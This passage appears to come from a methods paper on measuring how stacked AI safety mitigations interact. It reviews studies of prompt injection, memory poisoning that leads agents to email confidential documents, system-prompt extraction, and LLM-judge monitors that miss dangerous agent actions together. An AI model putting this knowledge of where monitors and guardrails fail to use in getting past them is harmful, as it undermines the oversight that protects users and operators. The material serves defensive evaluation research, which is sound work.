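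Crashed runs need to be handled separately. Agent Security Bench counts a crashed run as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov found that one defence, which puts markers around the user's task, caused the software for another agent to reject up to 71 of the 400 cases. The benchmark's attack success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it. But among the 320 cases that reached the model in all the runs, the defence raised attack success from 30.3% to 35.6%.

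An attack can also fail because the agent does nothing. On the same agent, a defence that warns about malicious instructions cut attack success by about 26 points, but in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool calls. Counting these as failed attacks is correct, but the developer should also report how often the agent acts.

### A procedure for two mitigations

A developer who can reset the system between runs could test a safety prompt and a classifier like this:

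1. Choose the test cases, the number of keys and the analysis in advance. Note which cases share a template.
2. Fix the version of the model and the settings of the classifier. Draw eight keys at random and record them.
3. For each case and key, create a block of four runs, one per cell. Randomise the order of the runs within each block and the order of the blocks.
4. Run each block on one server, starting every run with a new session. Repeat some runs without mitigations at the beginning and end of the test to check for changes in the system.
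5. Record crashed or rejected runs as missing, and report how many there are in each cell.
6. Remove the cell labels and any text that identifies the mitigations. Shuffle the answers and have the same judges score all of them.
7. Average each case's results over the keys, calculate its interaction, and take the standard error from the spread between cases. If cases share templates, use the spread between templates instead.

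With 100 cases, this takes 3,200 runs. If the cases were half hard and half easy, as in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.025. Randomising the order prevents changes in the system from consistently favouring one cell, but it doesn't create the kind of guarantee that Neyman proved.

A developer who can't reset the system can still use blocking, and random assignment again justifies the interval. The developer sorts 400 requests into 100 groups of four similar requests, based on harm category and an older model's results, then randomly assigns one request from each group to each cell. Each group gives one estimate of the interaction, and the spread between the 100 estimates gives the standard error. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar prove for pairs that this kind of variance estimate is correct on average if the effect is the same in every pair and too large otherwise,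 and the argument also works for groups of four.

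## Experiments that switch safety mitigations on and off

In their complete factorial test, Li and colleagues studied PACE, a defence for AI agents that checks each tool call just before it takes effect. The three parts they switched on and off work as follows:

- Path confinement blocks a call if secret or untrusted data could flow through it into an unsafe effect.
- Effect verification checks that the call does only what the user's request authorised.
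- Boundary adaptation changes how the system handles a call at the point of execution. Its main benefit was fewer refusals.

The design was crossed. Each of 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks ran once in all eight cells, for 9,336 outcomes. The agent used a single model, Qwen-3.8-27B, at temperature zero. Li and colleagues reported each benchmark separately, because the benchmarks define success differently, and they claimed no statistical significance for any effect. These are some of their results, in per cent:

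| Parts on | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, PASB | Attacks that succeeded, MSB | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Refusals, MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Path | 0.0 | 31.0 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 78.4 |
| Effect | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 64.6 | 99.3 |
| Boundary | 33.3 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 0.8 |
| Path and effect | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 65.2 | 98.5 |
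| Path and boundary | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 46.5 |
| Effect and boundary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 2.3 |

### Interactions in the cost of a defence

The clearest interactions in this test concern usefulness, not security. Path confinement alone cuts the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. With effect verification on, adding path confinement changes it from 64.6% to 65.2%. The interaction is therefore

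$$65.2-13.6-64.6+76.8=+63.8\text{ points}$$

With boundary adaptation on, it is +64.2 points, so the three-way interaction is close to zero. The explanation is that PACE's combiner can let a call through when path confinement blocks it but effect verification approves it.

The cell rates alone give only an upper limit on this interaction's standard error. The standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations, so the interaction's standard error is at most the sum of the four cells' standard errors. If the 198 AgentDojo cases are independent, that sum is about 12 points. Even at this limit, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 88 points.

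The refusal rate on MCPTox shows a second large interaction. Effect verification alone raises it from 42.2% to 99.3%, but only from 0.8% to 1.6% when boundary adaptation is on, an interaction of −56.3 points. A developer who tested effect verification alone would discard it because it refuses nearly everything.

Another striking pattern may be an artefact. On the ASB benchmark, the agent completed 30% of its tasks in the two cells with both path confinement and effect verification on, and none in the other six. Taken at face value, this is an interaction of +30 percentage points between the two mitigations. Li and colleagues checked that they had selected the right cases, but this didn't explain why the benchmark's own scorer returned zero in six cells. They treat the ASB figures as sensitive to implementation.

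The estimates also depend on the mix of cases. On the 60 cases from AgentDyn, the full defence halved task completion, from 66.7% to 33.3%, but on the entire benchmark the same model's completion rate fell by less than three percentage points.

### Attack success rates of zero

On AgentDojo, path confinement alone and effect verification alone each cut attack success from 37.4% to zero. Their interaction is $0-0-0+37.4=+37.4$ points, which equals the undefended rate. Effect verification alone stopped every attack, so there were none left for path confinement to catch.

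Li and colleagues warn that a test may be unable to identify a security benefit when no attacks succeed. They conclude that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own, because several smaller combinations did as well as all three parts together. The full combination could still have a benefit that the test missed. With no successes in 198 cases, the exact 95% interval for the true attack success rate extends to 1.8%, so path confinement could be stopping almost two attacks in 100 that effect verification would let through.

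The full set beat the pair of effect verification and boundary adaptation on one benchmark, WASP. But WASP contributed only 24 cases, and boundary adaptation alone also reached zero attack success there. On ASB, no attack succeeded in any cell, even without mitigations. The mitigations therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and every interaction in attack success on ASB is exactly zero.

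MSB is more informative about path confinement and effect verification, because neither reduced the attack success rate to zero without boundary adaptation. Their interaction is $5.8-7.1-4.5+24.8=+19.0$ points. On the ratio scale it is 4.5, where 1 means no interaction. If each had removed the same proportion of successful attacks with or without the other, the success rate with both would have been about 1.3%. It was 5.8%, slightly higher than the 4.5% with effect verification alone. The MSB rate is an average over stages of attack rather than a simple count of cases, so the usual formulas for its margin of error don't apply.

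An attack success rate can also be zero because the task gives the system no opportunity to fail. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested agents that had read a malicious instruction in one session and might follow it in a later one by emailing a confidential document to an attacker. Asked to draft an email, three undefended models leaked nothing in 40 runs each. They also sent almost no email of any kind. In a follow-up, Leong supplied the content and asked the agents to send the email:

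| Model | Leaks when asked to draft | Leaks when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

Any defence tested on the drafting task with these models would have appeared useless, alone or in combination. The follow-up changed both the content and the request to send, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

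### An output filter and a matching scorer

Scoring can produce zeros too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested six defences for secrets in a system prompt. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Five defences add security instructions to the prompt, rank or mark the user's text as less trusted, or screen that text before the model sees it. The sixth is an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt.

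Six defences allow 64 combinations. Deep and colleagues tested nine: no defence, each defence alone, all six together, and all six without the output filter. They did not test any pair of defences on its own. The unit is arguably a campaign rather than a single attack, because the attacker used the results of each round to prepare the next.

If the five other defences count as one factor, four of the nine configurations form a two-by-two test:

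| | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Other five off | Complete disclosure within 25 rounds | No leaks in three campaigns of 500 rounds |
| Other five on | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks over 500 rounds | No leaks in three campaigns of 500 rounds |

By this measure, the output filter alone does as well as the whole stack. Deep and colleagues report that the right-hand column is based on 15,000 attacks in total, but six campaigns of 5,000 attacks add up to 30,000.

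The table doesn't identify a useful interaction. The undefended system faced a much shorter campaign than the others, and each configuration faced its own adaptive attacker. Even with equal campaigns, the interaction would be

$$0-0-\bar Y(\text{other five})+\bar Y(\text{none})$$

which is just the number of leaks the other five prevent without the filter. It contains no information about what they add to the filter.

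The scorer counted a leak when an answer contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of at least seven words from the system prompt. The filter blocked answers that contained much the same strings, so a filtered system was very unlikely to be scored as leaking. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased or encoded secrets can escape both the filter and the scorer. Their results support using such a filter against verbatim leaks, but they don't show that it makes the other defences redundant. A fairer test would score leaks by a method unrelated to the filter and count how many harmless answers the filter blocks.

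### Guardrails and an adviser in a control room

A mitigation can interact with another mitigation or with the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides data on both kinds of interaction. The study simulated a nuclear power plant's control room run by a team of language-model agents with different roles. A session counted as a failure if an attacker's messages led the team to lose one of six critical safety functions, such as cooling the reactor core. The simulator detected the loss from the plant's state, so no judge had to interpret text.

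The main experiment switched a stack of ten guardrails and a safety adviser on and off. The adviser is another agent, which reviews decisions and reports concerns. Sessions started either in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, which makes eight cells. Each model faced about 72 sessions per cell, and the failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Start | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
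|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Off | 26.4 | 38.2 |
| Normal | On | Off | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| Normal | Off | On | 18.1 | 33.3 |
| Normal | On | On | 1.4 | 43.1 |
| Leak | Off | Off | 23.6 | 40.8 |
| Leak | On | Off | 29.2 | 44.4 |
| Leak | Off | On | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Leak | On | On | 29.2 | 33.3 |

With the adviser on, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4-mini's failures by 16.7 points in normal operation and by 11.1 points after a coolant leak. (The paper's text places the 11.1-point fall in the cells without the adviser, but the table shows a rise of 5.6 points there.) For Claude Haiku 4.5, the guardrails raised failures by 9.8 points in normal operation with the adviser on. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify guardrails independently of the model they protect.

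That conclusion is about a mitigation-by-model interaction, the difference between the guardrails' effects on the two models. The cell rates reveal where it comes from:

| Start | Adviser | Guardrails' effect, GPT-5.4-mini | Guardrails' effect, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | −5.6 | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Leak | Off | +5.6 | +3.6 | −2.0 |
| Normal | On | −16.7 | +9.8 | +26.5 |
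| Leak | On | −11.1 | 0.0 | +11.1 |

Without the adviser, the guardrails had almost the same effect on both models, but the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +14 points, so a moderate difference is possible. With the adviser, the effects differed by 19 points on average, with an interval from 4 to 33. Both intervals treat sessions as independent, although each cell used the same 36 groups of attack strategies twice.

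The adviser runs on the model under test, so turning it on gives one team a GPT adviser and the other a Claude adviser, which are different mitigations. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser rejected, in which attackers posed as authorities. The difference between the models may therefore reflect the quality of the adviser more than how the models respond to guardrails. Giving both teams the same adviser would separate the two explanations.

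The interaction between the guardrails and the adviser is a mitigation-by-mitigation interaction, and it has to be calculated for each model separately:

| Model | Normal | Leak | Average | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −11.1 | −16.7 | −13.9 | −27.4 to −0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +14.7 | −3.6 | +5.6 | −10 to +21 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the guardrails and the adviser together seem to prevent more failures than the sum of their separate effects, though the interval for this interaction barely excludes zero. Part of the interaction is built into the design, because one of the ten guardrails gives the adviser an independent veto and so has no effect when the adviser is off. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it is unclear from the data whether the interaction is positive or negative.

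Lee and colleagues generated new attacks for each model in this experiment, so differences in the models' failure rates also reflect the attacks each one faced. They therefore replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models. GPT-5.4-mini had failed less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiment (23.7% against 37.5%), but it failed slightly more often in the replay (11.4% against 8.7%).

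The replay compares models fairly on the same attacks, but it can't replace the main experiment for studying mitigations. Each recorded session ran only in its original cell, so no session ran both with and without guardrails. The curated set also contained no sessions from normal operation with both mitigations on, the cell with the most striking result.

### One defence at a time, on nine models

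Leong describes the main experiment on memory defences as a fully crossed factorial design with 5,040 runs. The factors were nine open-weight models, seven defence conditions, and the presence or absence of an attack, with 40 runs in each cell. The seven conditions were no defence and six defences used one at a time, so the design can identify interactions between a defence and a model but not between two defences.

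Two of the defences filtered the user's message, two filtered the documents the agent retrieved, and one added security rules to the prompt. The sixth, called Memory Sandbox, removed the tool for recalling stored facts. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Models | No defence | Each of the four filters | Security rules | Memory Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 97.5 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
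| Qwen-3.5-122B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The filters on the user's message failed because the malicious instruction arrived in a retrieved document, which they did not scan. The filters on retrieved documents scanned the instruction but didn't flag it.

Memory Sandbox lowered attack success by 100 percentage points for seven models and by 97.5 for an eighth, but raised it by 100 for QwQ-32B. A difference of 200 points is the largest possible defence-by-model interaction. The usual formula gives a standard error of almost zero, because all 40 runs in each of these cells, or all but one, had the same outcome.

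But the result for QwQ-32B disappeared when Leong restarted the software that served the model. At temperature zero, 40 runs of one scenario contain little more information than a single run. Leong therefore describes the intervals as measures of stability within a condition, which leave out variation between software versions and restarts. Another model, Qwen-3-32B, leaked in none of 40 runs under Memory Sandbox in April, in all 40 in June, and in none of seven in a later rerun.

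Every run also used the same attack, so the results can't show whether a defence would work as well against a different malicious document.

A smaller experiment by Leong does contain a two-by-two test of mitigations, using two OpenAI models. The tool for recalling facts was missing in all four cells. What varied was whether the agent could still list the names of stored facts and whether it could still search documents:

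| Tools also removed | Leaks, GPT-5.1 | Leaks, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 99 | 0 of 95 |
| Listing | 45 of 100 | 17 of 99 |
| Search | 0 of 285 | 0 of 173 |
| Listing and search | 0 of 253 | 0 of 194 |

The interaction is +29.7 points for GPT-5.1 and −17.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini. If the runs are independent, the intervals are about 17 to 43 and −25 to −10, so the signs clearly differ. Removing search stops every leak, so the interaction is just the effect of removing the listing tool alone, with its sign reversed. Removing that tool lowered leaks for GPT-5.1 and raised them for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither interaction therefore shows that the two removals reinforce or obstruct each other in any deeper sense. Removing search is the obvious choice for security with both models, but it rules out every task that needs search.

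These cells also come from data collected in July, when a software bug stored a placeholder in memory instead of the attacker's instruction. Leong later fixed the bug and reran some conditions, but not these four.

### When one switch changes several things

A factor is bundled when its switch changes more than one thing, as with the ten guardrails in the control room. Lee and colleagues ran only two of the 1,024 possible combinations, all off and all on, so we cannot estimate interactions between guardrails from their data. The results would look the same whether one guardrail or several caused the improvement for GPT-5.4-mini.

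The switch for effect verification in PACE also turns on several other components, including the combiner that can overrule path confinement. The interaction of +63.8 points in completed tasks correctly describes what happens when a developer adds the whole bundle. It doesn't show that checking authorised effects would have the same benefit without the combiner. A developer who wanted to reuse only the checker would need a test that switches the checker and the combiner separately.

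Memory Sandbox also makes two changes, denying the agent the stored text and altering the list of tools it sees. Leong separated these by keeping the recall tool but making it return nothing. GPT-5.1 then leaked in none of 210 runs, compared with 74 of 99 when the tool was missing. The model searched the documents and found the malicious instruction again when the tool was missing, but did not search when the tool was present and returned nothing. These cells also come from the July collection, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

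*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines a bundled factor in the most detail. The factor is the scaffold, software that organises a model's calls and combines the answers. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Each set-up used the same benchmark items, so Gringras resampled whole items to calculate the confidence intervals.

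One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer the parts in separate calls and combine the results in a final call. It lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

But most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions that Gringras traced, 75 had visible options when the model split them. Only eight of the 423 calls that then answered parts of questions included options. The final call included the whole question again, but nearly all the earlier calls had answered without the options.

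Gringras then gave the options back to the calls that answered the parts. Five models tried 200 questions each on bias and truthfulness:

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Safe answers, split without options | Safe answers, split with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
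| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |
| All five | 854 | 681 | 784 | 60% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers lost. An early post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, concluded that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The October 2026 version of the paper more cautiously calls the lost options a plausible explanation for part of the fall, and notes that the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from format and how much from reasoning. Restoring the options also added an instruction to consider them, and the answers it produced came from a separate run.

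Factorial notation makes the remaining problem clear. There are two factors, splitting the question and hiding the options, and the table covers three of the four cells. The missing cell is the whole question with its options hidden. If that cell had $X$ safe answers out of 1,000, the interaction would be

$$681-784-X+854=751-X$$

Without $X$, the data show the effect of hiding the options when the question is split (−103), but not when it is whole. The 60% is therefore the share recovered by fixing the options while keeping the split. If the two changes interact, removing the split first would give a different share.

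A separate experiment by Gringras asked whole questions without options, but it can't supply the missing cell because it used other items and a different scoring method, in which a language model judged the open-ended answers. Safe answers were 4.8 points more common in the open-ended format on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points more common on a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Because format and scoring changed together, Gringras attributes these gaps to the whole measuring procedure.

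### Null results

To support a claim that an effect is negligible, an analyst has to choose a margin in advance and show that the interval lies inside it. Gringras did this for the scaffolds' average effects, with a margin of two points either way.

One of the scaffolds resembles a safety mitigation because it adds a second call in which the model reviews its answer for unsafe, biased or false content. This scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average. The 90% interval, the usual one for this kind of test, ran from −1.4 to −0.3, so the average effect was statistically significant but small enough to count as negligible by the test's standard.

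The average hid large effects in opposite directions. On the bias benchmark, the review lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on the others. It added 4.1 points on a truthfulness benchmark. Only four of 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct questioning on a single benchmark met the two-point standard.

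Averages over models can mislead in the same way. Map-reduce changed sycophancy scores by only +0.4 points overall, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Llama 4 started too low to fall by as much as Opus did, so part of the difference may be a floor effect.

The same standard applies to interactions. In the control room, the interval for Claude Haiku 4.5 ran from −10 to +21 points, which is too wide to show whether the guardrails and the adviser act independently. Lee and colleagues would have needed roughly ten times as many sessions just to get an interval narrow enough to fit within a margin of five points either way. An equivalence test also needs attacks that succeed often enough for an effect to be detectable. The exact zeros on ASB would pass any margin, but only because no attack worked in the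 first place.

### Conflict between defences

Machine-learning security researchers describe defences that combine badly as "conflicting". Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, studied methods for proving who owns a model together with methods for protecting privacy or resisting manipulated inputs, and found conflicts in several pairs. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, treat a combination as ineffective if any of its defences becomes much less effective.

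Conflict in this sense is different from a statistical interaction. It compares the combination with a defence used alone, which takes two cells for each defence. An interaction takes four. If $M_A$ measures how well defence A does its own job, the two quantities are

$$\text{change under conflict}=M_A(11)-M_A(10)$$

$$\text{interaction}=M_A(11)-M_A(10)-M_A(01)+M_A(00)$$

The first is the simple effect of B on A's measure with A on. For two mitigations meant to reduce the same failures, it is natural to say that they conflict if the pair fails more often than one of them alone. The two definitions can then disagree in either direction:

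| Example | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt (A) and classifier (B) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.15 | No |
| A and a harmful B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| Path confinement (A) and boundary adaptation (B) on PASB | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.40 | +0.09 | Yes |

In the first row, the running example, the interaction is positive, but the two mitigations together work better than either alone. In the second row, which is invented, B adds 0.10 to the failure rate whether or not A is on, so the interaction is zero even though adding B to A makes the system worse.

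The third row comes from the test by Li and colleagues, with effect verification off. Path confinement alone stopped six of the 24 attacks that had succeeded on the undefended agent. With boundary adaptation also on, the net reduction was one attack. The difference is five cases out of 58, from a single run. The standard error of the interaction could be from about 4 to 26 points, depending on which cases failed in which cells, so the conflict may not hold for other cases.

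An interaction may not be defined for the pairs of defences that Szyller and Asokan studied. One way to prove ownership of a model is to train a hidden mark into it and later check that the mark is still there. The check's success rate has no useful meaning for a model that never had a mark, so two of the four cells are missing. The comparison that defines conflict is still possible because it needs only the marked model with and without the second defence.

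## Whether stacked safeguards fail on the same inputs

A common argument for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the pair should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the argument to ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten then fail together with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion.

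This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If all the layers fail on the same requests, ten layers together miss 10% of requests, the same as one layer.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, covers the cases in between. Suppose that a common cause of failure, such as a gap in the training data that every layer shares, occurs with probability at most $\gamma$. When it is absent, the layers fail independently with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ The joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that every layer lets through, is then at most

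$$\gamma+\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3\cdots$$

Adding layers shrinks the product but does not change $\gamma$. If ten layers each miss 10% and a common cause affects 1% of requests, the bound is about 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent layers.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently, as software engineers had hoped, and found that they don't. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement about how much. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists whether protection layers are independent as a key unanswered question for AI agents.

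### From joint misses to the interaction coefficient

Take a set of inputs that all cause harm when there is no safeguard, so $\bar Y(00)=1$. Each of two safeguards reads the input and either blocks it or lets it through, and neither changes what the other sees. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their separate miss rates and $p_{12}$ their joint miss rate. These are the failure rates in the other three cells, so the interaction is

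$$1-p_1-p_2+p_{12}$$

The covariance of the two misses is $p_{12}-p_1p_2$, the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the separate ones. Replacing $p_{12}$ by $p_1p_2+\text{cov}$ gives

$$1-p_1-p_2+p_1p_2+\text{cov}=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)+\text{cov}$$

The interaction is therefore the share of inputs that both safeguards catch. Independent safeguards have a large positive interaction whenever they are any good. For two safeguards that each miss 10%:

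| How the misses overlap | Joint miss rate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0% | +0.80 |
| Independent | 1% | +0.81 |
| Always on the same input | 10% | +0.90 |

The developer cares about the joint miss rate, which differs tenfold between the last two rows, while the coefficient rises by a ninth. The ratio interaction is a better guide here because it equals $p_{12}/(p_1p_2)$, which is 1 under independence.

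The additive interaction is proportional to the share of inputs that would cause harm without safeguards. In the running example, where the ratio interaction is 1, the additive interaction of +0.15 is $0.40\times0.50\times0.75$, which is the failure rate without mitigations multiplied by the proportions by which the safety prompt and the classifier each reduce it.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

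Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses for five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language-model judges that read the action and return a verdict. Yang ran all five on the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. No safeguard's verdict affects another's, so the separate verdicts are enough to calculate the miss rate of any stack of these safeguards.

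This table compares two pairs, counting an escalation to a human reviewer as a catch:

| | Rules and Opus judge | Haiku and Opus judges |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first safeguard | 75 (13.4%) | 59 (10.5%) |
| Missed by the second safeguard | 59 (10.5%) | 59 (10.5%) |
| Missed by both | 7 (1.3%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Expected joint misses if independent | 7.9 (1.4%) | 6.2 (1.1%) |
| Interaction | +0.773 | +0.841 |
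| Interaction if independent | +0.775 | +0.800 |

The two judges together miss nearly five times as many actions as we would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates, but this raises the interaction coefficient only from 0.800 to 0.841. An analyst who saw only the two pairs' coefficients, 0.773 and 0.841, would have little reason to suspect that the second pair lets through four times as many dangerous actions as the first.

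The other pairs follow the same pattern. The correlation between two safeguards' misses, written $\varphi$, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It lies between −0.04 and +0.04 for the four pairs that combine rules with a judge, and between +0.15 and +0.60 for the six pairs of judges. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses did with each other.

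The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than the pooled correlations suggest. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the cloud and infrastructure collection, but only about 6% in each of the other two. The Opus judge missed very few of the cloud actions. Pooling therefore combines one collection that is hard for the rules with two that are harder for the judge, which hides some overlap within each collection. In the largest collection, the rules and the Opus judge missed six of the same actions, compared with about three expected from their separate miss rates if they failed independently.

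An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association between the misses. For the rules and the Opus judge, it was 0.86 over all the actions but 2.18 when Yang compared actions within the same collection. The other three rule pairs also had within-collection odds ratios above 1. None of the four was significant, so this may be chance, but a developer whose traffic resembles a single collection shouldn't assume that the combined miss rate equals the product of the separate miss rates.

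Yang also tried to establish independence with an equivalence test, which required the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. No rule pair passed after correction for multiple tests. When escalations were counted as catches, three of the four pairs had too few joint misses for the test to succeed even if the true odds ratio had been exactly 1. Yang concludes that the study detected no coupling between rules and judges but did not establish independence.

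A further test used 558 risky shell commands collected by another team. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the misses within each pair of rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

### What another safeguard adds

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers: how many independent layers would produce it if each missed inputs at the stack's typical rate. The typical rate $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, and

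$$n_{\text{mult}}=\frac{\ln p_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

For the Haiku and Opus judges, this is $\ln 0.052/\ln 0.105$, or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and the Opus judge, it is 2.1. When escalations count as misses, every pair of judges equals 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together equal only 1.65.

When two safeguards have unequal miss rates, the formula gives more than 1 even if every input that the better one misses also gets past the worse one. On the cloud collection, such overlap between the rules and a judge would give 1.54 to 1.73, so Yang reports this minimum beside each estimate.

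A safeguard's miss rate when tested alone turned out to be a poor guide to what it adds. Yang took each possible trio of judges and counted how many of the dangerous actions that they missed a further safeguard would catch, with escalations counted as misses:

| Added safeguard | Miss rate alone | Further actions caught, for each trio |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0, 3, 6, 13 |
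| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

In factorial-test terms, the last column is the safeguard's simple effect with the three judges on, expressed as a count. The rules and the average judge have almost the same miss rate on their own, but the rules add far more.

Yang then extended the rules with a pack of patterns for cloud systems. This cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it did not improve any trio, because the judges already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

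The results also depend on how escalations are counted. Besides allowing, warning or blocking, a safeguard could return "review", which sends the action to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If a review counts as a catch, it missed 1.4% of them, the best result of any judge. If a review counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%, an ordinary result. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, and counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that escalated most each time. The right choice depends on whether someone will review the actions in time. That person is another layer of the stack, and Yang had no data on how often human reviewers miss dangerous actions.

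Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of these, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had answered. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection and 32% in the collection used to tune the rules, so comparing the judge's results across collections also compares different mixes of the two versions.

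Comparisons between stacks are more reliable, since Yang reused each verdict in every stack that contained the judge. The correlation with the rules was close to zero for both versions. But the setting "Opus judge on" covered two different treatments, which a developer would not have known without the log.

### Shared difficulty or a shared blind spot

Two judges may fail together because they have the same flaw, or because some inputs are hard for any judge. As Yang notes, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough by themselves. Let $d$ be the probability that a safeguard of some type misses a given input. If two such safeguards fail independently on each input, their joint miss rate is the average of $d^2$, and

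$$E[d^2]=\big(E[d]\big)^2+\operatorname{var}(d)$$

The joint miss rate therefore exceeds the product of the separate rates whenever difficulty varies. For safeguards of different types, with difficulties $d_A$ and $d_B$, the covariance of $d_A$ and $d_B$ replaces the variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that this covariance can be negative, in which case the pair does better than if the two failed independently. This could happen if inputs that are hard for rules are easy for judges.

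Either explanation can account for the misses of the Haiku and Opus judges:

- **Shared difficulty.** Suppose that 21% of the dangerous actions are hard. Each judge misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other, and none of the rest.
- **Shared blind spot.** Suppose that both judges always miss the same 4.9% of actions, and that each independently misses 5.9% of the rest.

Both explanations give a miss rate of 10.5% for each safeguard alone and about 5.2% for the two together. The four cells of the factorial test are therefore the same under either explanation, and no regression on them can distinguish the two.

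To go further, an analyst needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the pair. Yang measured each action's difficulty by the share of the other safeguards that missed it. But if all the judges have the same blind spot, actions in it will look difficult by this measure. The results also depended on which safeguards the measure included. Difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the judges' excess joint misses when the measure used only the other two judges, and for 31.8% when it also used the rules. With escalations counted as misses, the figures were 61.8% and 48.1%. Yang concludes that the data can't determine how much of the excess is due to difficulty.

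Yang tested directly whether disguising a command, for example by encoding it, helps an action get past both judges. The disguised actions got past both less often than other actions did. But at most three disguised actions got past both, so the comparison can exclude only a strong effect.

The distinction matters for choosing a fix, though it doesn't affect the joint miss rate on these inputs. Replacing one judge with a model that lacks the flaw would help if the judges share a blind spot, but much less if the actions are hard for every model.

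### Seven safeguards under attack

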